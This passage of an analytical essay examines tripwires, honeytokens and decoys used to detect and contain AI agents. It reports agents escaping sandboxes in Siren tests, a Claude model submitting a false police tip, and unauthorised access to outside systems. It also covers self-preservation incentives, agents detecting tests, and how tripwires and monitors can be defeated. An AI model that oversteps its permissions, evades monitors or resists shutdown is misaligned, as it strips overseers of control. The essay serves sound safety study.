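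A replay is a good test of the filter because the agents' actions are real, the decoy text either appears in a request or does not, and researchers can check many sessions without running the agents again. A replay cannot show what an agent would have done after the block, because nothing interrupted it in the original session. The agent might have stopped, reported the error or tried something else, and Anthropic's team expects some models to try to work around such errors. "Interrupted" therefore means that the filter would have blocked at least one request. Researchers would need a live test to learn how many of those agents the filter would have contained.

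The agents also had no experience of honeytokens stopping their work, so the replay measures detection of agents that were not trying to avoid honeytokens. The laboratory tests of container alarms had the same limitation.

### False alarms in ordinary work

The 93% detection rate does not measure how often honeytokens interrupt legitimate work. Measuring false alarms requires many ordinary sessions, in which agents do permitted work in sound sandboxes. The 459 sessions without a recorded escape are too few. Even if no honeytoken had appeared in any of them, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.65% at 95% confidence, or 6,500 false alarms per million sessions. The actual rate may be far lower, because permitted work should rarely touch a decoy.

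Escapes also occurred in 74% of the replay's sessions, so almost any alert would have been real. They should be much rarer in properly built sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated search of transcripts from the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the search found no model that broke the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside, although models had used various faulty settings.

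Suppose an agent escapes in one session in 100,000. If honeytokens catch 93% of escapes and raise a false alarm in one legitimate session in 100,000, only about half of their alerts will be real. About 19 alerts per million sessions would still be manageable, but each false one would stop an agent in the middle of legitimate work.

Some agents delegate parts of a task to subagents. Under the default settings of Anthropic's tool, blocking a subagent can also block the agent that started it. This helps contain a group of agents that has strayed, but a false alarm could halt the whole group.

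Someone could cause such interruptions on purpose. Pogorelec notes that an attacker who obtained a honeytoken could use it to block an organisation's requests until the organisation replaced the token. A strict rule on broken seals would have created a similar risk in New Jersey's elections.

### Staged tests of a model's conduct

Siren, which supplied the sessions for the replay, is itself a honeypot. Each scenario gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Siren tests what a model tends to do, whereas a honeytoken in daily use should reveal what a particular agent has just done. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before releasing them.

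The test has more than 1,700 scenarios. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, describes the conditions. The instructions may encourage the model to look further, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one, so an escape in the test does not reach real systems.

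Siren distinguishes three kinds of behaviour: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic regards the third as misaligned, and it became much less frequent from one generation of models to the next.

| Model | Scenarios with unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

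Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and the newest models. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. For any of these models, at most about one in 13 attempts ended in unauthorised use, assuming the worst case in which the model with the most unauthorised use also reached outside least often.

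This matters for tripwires because an agent that reaches a honeytoken outside the sandbox triggers it, whatever the agent does next. With the newest models, most alerts in scenarios like these would come from agents that looked outside the sandbox and went no further. These alerts would be correct, since the agent did cross a boundary, but they could make people respond less carefully to later alerts, as false alarms do.

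Anthropic has not established why the newer models do better. It suggests that training on examples and practice tasks that teach models to respect boundaries may have helped. Some models also show signs of knowing when they are being tested. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a sandboxed agent that worked out that AISI was testing it. Good conduct in a staged scenario may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

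O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested remedies. The simplest was to describe the sandbox and its limits to the model and tell it to stop and report when it lacked permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

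Unlike the countermeasures that the Los Alamos team proposed for seals, these remedies have measured results. But a result of 0% does not rule out the behaviour. If a model completed 1,700 scenarios without any unauthorised use, the true rate in such scenarios could be up to about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic cautions that none of these percentages is an estimate of the risk in real use, and that the remedies do not replace a correctly configured sandbox.

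### Decoys against outside attackers

When an outsider sends an AI agent into a network, the defender doesn't mind interrupting its work, so blocking it does little harm as long as no legitimate user triggers the block. But the defender can see only what the agent does to the network. The company that runs an agent can also read its instructions and full transcript, and can change the model or its environment.

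In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoy services to try to identify which model was choosing an attacking agent's actions and which harness it was using. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

Their method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, it identified the right one in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the models, but the agents' other behaviour still did.

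These decoys work more like a tag than a seal, because they identify an agent that has already entered the decoy. They could help a defender recognise the same software in several attacks. The accuracy figures do not measure how many attackers would enter a decoy. They also come from a choice among models that the researchers had already studied, and an attacker may use a different one.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) measured how decoys affect an agent's work. The researchers gave six models 11 hacking exercises, each requiring the agent to find a hidden piece of text. Without decoys, the agents succeeded 41% of the time. The researchers then added decoys to exercises that a model had already solved, so that any change in performance was more likely to come from the decoys than from the difficulty of the exercise.

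Agents that still succeeded typically needed 20 more turns, where a turn is one round of choosing an action and seeing its result. The effect on success ranged from none to a model failing every exercise it had previously solved. Golinelli and colleagues were mainly worried about the reverse situation, in which a criminal plants false evidence to mislead a company's security agent. They did not test network defence, and their agents had no warning that there might be decoys.

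Tracebit has tested decoys in conditions closer to a real network, but it sells decoys and so has a commercial interest in the results. Its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) reports that all 59 runs of an AI attack tool in Amazon's cloud touched a decoy, most of them within five minutes. With 59 runs, the true rate at which the tool touches a decoy could still be as low as 95%. The test also covered only one tool, and a network's owner needs to know whether the next tool to attack would touch a decoy too.

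A month earlier, Tracebit (2026) had reported how a combination of decoys affected attacks by OpenAI's Astra model.

| Average per run | Without decoys | With combined decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Cost of using the model | $5.55 | $21.77 |
| Objectives completed | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The time with decoys includes work the agent did after reaching an objective, so the delay before the first real damage may have been much shorter than it appears in the table. The attacker still completed about one objective per run, at a price that would deter few criminals.

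Like locks, decoys that waste an attacker's time delay the attack. The extra 72 minutes are useful if someone sees the alert and disconnects the attacker within that time. If nobody reads alerts for days, the delay achieves little, although the fall in completed objectives would still help.

None of these tests shows how decoys would perform against an attacker who had prepared for them, whereas the Los Alamos testers had practised their attacks on seals. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacking agents recognised some honeypots, so results with unsuspecting agents may overstate how well decoys work.

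### Actions discovered weeks or months later

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had not known about the claim because their system had treated the message as spam and never passed it to detectives.

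Anthropic could still quote the model's message in October, so the evidence had lasted, but the company had not read it in time. The police called the delay unacceptable. Of the four steps that a seal depends on, the one that failed was reading, as with the New Jersey seals that nobody inspected.

A honeytoken would probably not have helped, because the agent did harm on a site it had permission to visit, where there was no decoy. It was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so visiting real websites was part of its work. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

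The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Others involved running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

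In August, Anthropic had acknowledged a gap in how it reviewed records. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can work well for finding behaviour that recurs in many sessions, but it is a poor way to find a single serious event. If one transcript in ten were reviewed, that event would go unread nine times out of ten.

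An earlier incident went undetected for longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three similar incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

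Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a very small test, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

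The search also gives a rough rate for serious incidents of about one per 120 million transcripts. A detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would produce about 480 false alarms alongside the four real incidents. Anthropic found the police tip after it had published this result. The tip does not contradict the result, because the company considers the cases in its October report much less severe.

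People can also read an alarm and wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in the environments where it trains models, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. By spring 2026 the monitors were flagging faults faster than staff could deal with them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false positive, so the faulty environment stayed in use too long. Shop staff reacted similarly to frequent alarms.

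Anthropic's changes since July rely less on someone reading a transcript later. A new classifier monitors high-risk evaluations for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false police tip, because that agent was supposed to be online. According to Stan, Anthropic had also turned off live internet access for its internal tests by October, which would have stopped the tip.

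## Whether fragile tripwires can constrain a capable AI agent

Most of the agents in these tests and incidents were not trying to avoid detection. An agent that was trying might do to its tripwires what the Los Alamos testers did to seals. The argument has three steps:

1. Trained people defeated every seal they studied.
2. A capable AI agent resembles a trained tester.
3. A capable agent will therefore defeat its tripwires.

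The conclusion that tripwires cannot constrain such an agent also depends on assuming that a tripwire is useless once an agent can defeat it.

### Bostrom on tripwires

Writers on AI had similar worries years before companies set tripwires for AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires as one way to limit an AI far more intelligent than people. His tripwires would shut down the whole project if the AI crossed a line. A summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists three kinds:

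- behavioural tripwires, which detect attempts to get out of confinement;
- ability tripwires, which use regular tests to look for new skills or unusually fast improvement;
- content tripwires, which monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in its final goals.

A honeytoken outside a sandbox is a behavioural tripwire. The capability thresholds that Karnofsky calls tripwires are closer to ability tripwires.

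Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful, particularly during development and in combination with other methods. But he warned that an advanced AI might subvert one in a way nobody had anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work. Impatient developers are a problem even if no AI can defeat the tripwire. Shop staff weakened anti-theft tags in much the same way when they stopped answering the alarms.

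*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, argues that tripwires may only delay a superintelligent AI. They don't make its full abilities safe to use, and a less careful developer may meanwhile build an AI without them. The guide adds that the delay could still help if researchers use it to find a better solution.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat tripwires as an engineering problem. They recommend internal barriers that keep an AI away from its tripwires, because an AI with full control of its own hardware could remove them. They also recommend several dissimilar layers of containment, since any one may be flawed. Like Bostrom, they worry about the people involved, because developers who think a tripwire is raising false alarms may ignore it or turn it off.

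These writers were mostly concerned with an AI determined to escape. Current agents can be highly skilled at hacking without aiming to escape. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built scenarios to tempt recent Claude models, which often reached outside the sandbox but seldom misused what they found. The argument from seals therefore applies mainly to agents that may exist later, or that someone has deliberately set to attack.

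### Defeating a seal once

The Los Alamos record supports the claim that trained people defeated every seal they studied, but the argument also requires knowing how often attempts succeed. The record does not show this because it counts only successful attacks. A seal that reveals nine in ten attempts can still be listed as defeated.

Johnston's team lists as a common myth the idea that a seal is useless because someone can defeat it. DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it* reproduces the list. Another myth on it is that only experts can easily defeat a seal, so the team was not trying to reassure anyone.

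Johnston treats vulnerability as a matter of degree and says good deterrents make attacks "hard, costly or risky, but not necessarily impossible". This defence of seals holds only when people use them well. It does not apply to New Jersey, where nobody had a protocol for inspecting the seals, or to a company that sets tripwires and leaves the alerts unread.

### How an agent resembles a tester

Adversaries can adapt. Los Alamos testers chose their attacks after studying the seal, and shop thieves learn to defeat new tags. A detection rate measured before the adversary has adapted may therefore not last. This caution applies to Pogorelec's figure that Anthropic's honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of recorded escapes.

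An adversary may also need to find only one weakness, while the designer has to find them all. Suppose a monitoring system has ten parts, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one part is seriously flawed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Layers help because an adversary who gets past one flawed part still has to get past the others.

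Designers tend to overestimate their own work. Babcock and colleagues quote Schneier's law, the saying that anyone can invent a security system that they cannot break themselves. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester's finding that an ordinary virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, is not enough to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. A virtual machine is a barrier rather than a tripwire, but many tripwires rely on a barrier to keep the agent away from the monitor and its records.

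The last similarity is that both seals and tripwires need their evidence to survive until someone reads it. Johnston thought existing seals failed mostly because it did not. A log that the agent can edit has the same weakness as a seal that an intruder can repair.

### How an agent's position differs

A software tripwire can send an alert to another computer in under a second. If the agent has no access to that computer, it cannot remove the alert afterwards. This solves the seal's problem of keeping evidence safe, provided that the tripwire detects the act.

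Software tripwires are also quick to change. Replacing the IAEA's metal seal has taken years, but a company can issue new decoys in a day, so anything an adversary has learned about the old ones may soon be out of date.

Tripwires are also cheaper to test than seals. Sponsors rarely paid for rigorous tests of seals, but a company can run a tripwire through 1,000 staged sessions for which it already knows the right answer. If the tripwire catches 950, its true detection rate for similar sessions is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

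But an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, a complication that tests of seals do not have. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to show that if a strategic AI can always tell a test from real use, and cares only about real use, its good conduct in tests is no evidence of how it will behave later. A thousand staged sessions would then measure the tripwire accurately only against cooperative agents.

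Finally, the testers had advantages that an agent may lack. They could obtain samples, practise on them and start again after a mistake. An agent working on a single task may never have seen the tripwire, and its first failure may end the session. Babcock and colleagues give this as a reason to combine tripwires with layers of containment, so that a failed attempt has consequences and the AI cannot build on its progress from one attempt to the next.

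### Differences that may not last

Some of these differences shrink as agents become more skilled. The Los Alamos testers often needed much longer to master an attack than to think of it. A more skilled agent may need less practice and fewer samples. If it also works faster, an immediate alert leaves people less time to act.

Others shrink as agents learn more about the monitoring. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought researchers could keep such details from an AI because they controlled everything it learned from. That no longer holds for most models. Kovařík and colleagues note that developers now train them on a large part of the internet, which includes published work on tests and monitoring. A company can still keep the details of its own tripwires private, but it should assume that a capable model knows the general methods.

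Whether an agent gets a second attempt depends largely on how its operator responds to the first alert. An operator that investigates can stop the agent and examine its other sessions, whereas just restarting the task lets the agent try again.

A more skilled agent does not make decoys more expensive to replace, and it cannot stop an alert that is already beyond its reach. But a company can lose these advantages by leaving the same tripwires in place for years or by failing to read the alerts.

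### Stopping, revealing and deterring

A tripwire can constrain an agent by stopping an act in progress, revealing it afterwards, or deterring it. A tripwire that does one of these well can do the others poorly.

A tripwire can prevent harm only if the alert and the response both come before the harm occurs. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that AI agents attacking a cloud account took a critical action after 14 minutes on average, which left defenders barely eight minutes to respond. A security team that reads its alerts each morning would usually be too late. An automatic block is fast enough, and Anthropic combined one with honeytokens for this purpose.

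An early warning doesn't help if people see it and don't act. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity by an agent in late May 2026 but took no action until 4 or 5 July. The agents remained active for more than a month after the team first detected the activity.

A tripwire that only reveals an act afterwards is enough when the operator can repair the damage. Detection can also be more useful with an AI agent than with a burglar, because every copy of a model has the same trained parameters. Evidence from one session can lead the developer to retrain the model or withdraw all its copies, whereas catching one burglar does not change how other burglars behave.

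Johnston regards the threat of capture and punishment as a major factor in the success of any security mechanism. This threat deters an agent before it acts, but only if the agent expects to be monitored. A tripwire that the agent does not suspect cannot deter it, though it may still catch it. Similarly, retailers found that tags seemed to reduce losses more when shoppers could see them. An operator can get some deterrence and some detection by telling agents that tripwires exist but not where they are.

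### How likely detection has to be

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Suppose an agent gains *G* from a forbidden act if nobody detects it. If someone does, with probability *q*, the agent forfeits the gain and also loses *L*. Its expected return is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. The act is not worth attempting if this is negative, which happens when

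*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's idea to AI models, except that in their model the AI keeps its gain even if an auditor catches it. The expected return is then *G* − *qL*, so the condition becomes *q* > *G*/*L*. This version suits acts whose benefit nobody can take back, such as reading a secret.

| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the agent forfeits its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
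|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| *G* | Over 50% | No rate is enough |
| 4*G* | Over 20% | Over 25% |
| 20*G* | Over 4.8% | Over 5% |
| 100*G* | Over 1.0% | Over 1% |

A fragile tripwire can deter an agent that has much to lose. If the loss from being caught is 20 times the gain from succeeding, an agent that would escape detection 19 times out of 20 still does better by not trying. An agent with nothing to lose does better by trying whenever it has any chance of success.

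Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of *q*, the chance that the tripwire catches an attempt. A tripwire that catches half of all attempts will not deter an agent that believes it catches only 1%. A tripwire that seldom works may still deter an agent that believes it usually does.

One of Bostrom's other proposals satisfies a condition of this kind. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to receive secret codes that people hand over one at a time. The next code is always worth 99% of the value still available to the AI, so misbehaviour can improve at most the remaining 1%. With *L* at 99 and *G* at 1, deterring the agent takes an added risk of about 1%. Bostrom supposes that the risk of losing the next code is at least 2% if the AI misbehaves and under 1% if it cooperates, so the added risk is more than 1%.

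He thought the scheme might fail. The AI might distrust the people who held the codes, or fear that others would replace them, and take dangerous precautions. People might also be unable to tell whether the AI's work was really good for them.

### What an agent has to lose

If the operator responds to a tripwire only by blocking the forbidden act, *L* is zero, because an agent that tries and fails is no worse off than one that never tried. If the operator ends the whole session, the agent loses the chance to finish its legitimate work. But an agent that cannot complete the task within its permissions has little reason to protect the session.

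Writers disagree about whether penalties beyond the current task can deter an AI at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual sanctions may fail because AI agents do not necessarily share human interests. It also warns against giving them those interests, because an agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

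*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties could influence AI agents even if they feel no fear or pain. It defines an agent by its goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, so a penalty that makes those outcomes less likely could change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that AIs without property "have nothing to lose", while those with property could face sanctions much as companies do.

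The reply about goals removes one objection but does not show how large *L* is for present agents. A penalty matters only if it affects an outcome the agent pursues, so a fine or a shutdown next month is irrelevant to an agent whose goal ends with today's task. Present agents also seldom own anything that a fine could take.

A large loss can also backfire, because an AI with more to lose from a shutdown has more reason to prevent one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI that people may shut down and that can, at some finite cost, act to remove that risk. It proves that the AI gains from doing so whenever it gives enough weight to the future. The proof assumes a misaligned, far-sighted AI, and the paper does not estimate how likely such an AI is.

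Developers can penalise a model through further training, which doesn't depend on the model wanting money or freedom. In Agarwal and colleagues' system, one model writes code and another checks it. When the checker catches a mistake, the penalty is an update to the first model's parameters. With rewards that adapted during training, this reduced false or invented answers on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The result is good evidence that consequences in training can change a small model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a finished agent weighs the chance of detection before it acts.

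The same work shows a problem with relying on severe penalties. When the first model behaves well, the checker finds little and has less reason to keep checking. At the point where neither model would gain by changing its behaviour, doubling the penalty halves the rate of checking but does not change the rate of misbehaviour. Agarwal and colleagues note that real training will not generally settle at this point, which is why they keep adjusting the rewards. But a company could make the same mistake by reading fewer alerts because its agents seem well behaved.

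### Repeated attempts

A weak tripwire becomes more useful when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. If each attempt has a 20% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten of ten attempts go undetected is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Attempts | All unnoticed at 20% detection | All unnoticed at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
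| 20 | 1% | 36% |

The calculation holds only if each attempt's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the 20% is instead the chance that a tripwire can detect the agent's method at all, a method that passes once will pass every time, and the chance that ten attempts go unnoticed is still 80%. A company can reduce this problem by using different kinds of tripwires and changing them, though combining detectors also adds false alarms.

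Repeated testing can restrain an agent as well as expose it. In a simplified example by Kovařík and colleagues, a company puts a misaligned AI through 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks if it passes. The company would notice any misbehaviour in the tests. The AI cannot tell tests from real tasks and gains nothing unless the company uses it, so its best policy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it misbehaves in about ten of the real tasks instead of all 10,000.

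In this example, the AI's only punishment is losing its later opportunities, and that is enough to prevent 99.9% of the misbehaviour. The result depends on the AI being unable to recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues also show that if the AI sometimes receives clear evidence that a task is real, extra tests may not improve the chance of exposing it.

### When the first success is enough

Ten misbehaviours may be tolerable if each is a small theft or a badly written program. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected, an average of four succeed before one is caught. A shop can survive losing four coats, and the arrest that follows may prevent many more thefts.

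The same tripwire protects poorly against an act that does irreversible harm, such as publishing a model's parameters or destroying the only copy of a hospital's records. It misses the first attempt 80% of the time, and the high chance of detecting at least one of the next nine can't undo the harm. Reducing the chance of missing the first attempt to 1% would take one tripwire that detects 99% of attempts, or 21 independent tripwires that each detect 20%. Babcock and colleagues make a related point about dangerous AI in general, that many predicted scenarios allow no second chances.

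Irreversible harm also weakens deterrence. If a successful act puts the agent beyond its operator's control, the operator can no longer impose a loss, even if the tripwire recorded the act. For such acts, *q* is the chance that someone detects and stops the attempt in time.
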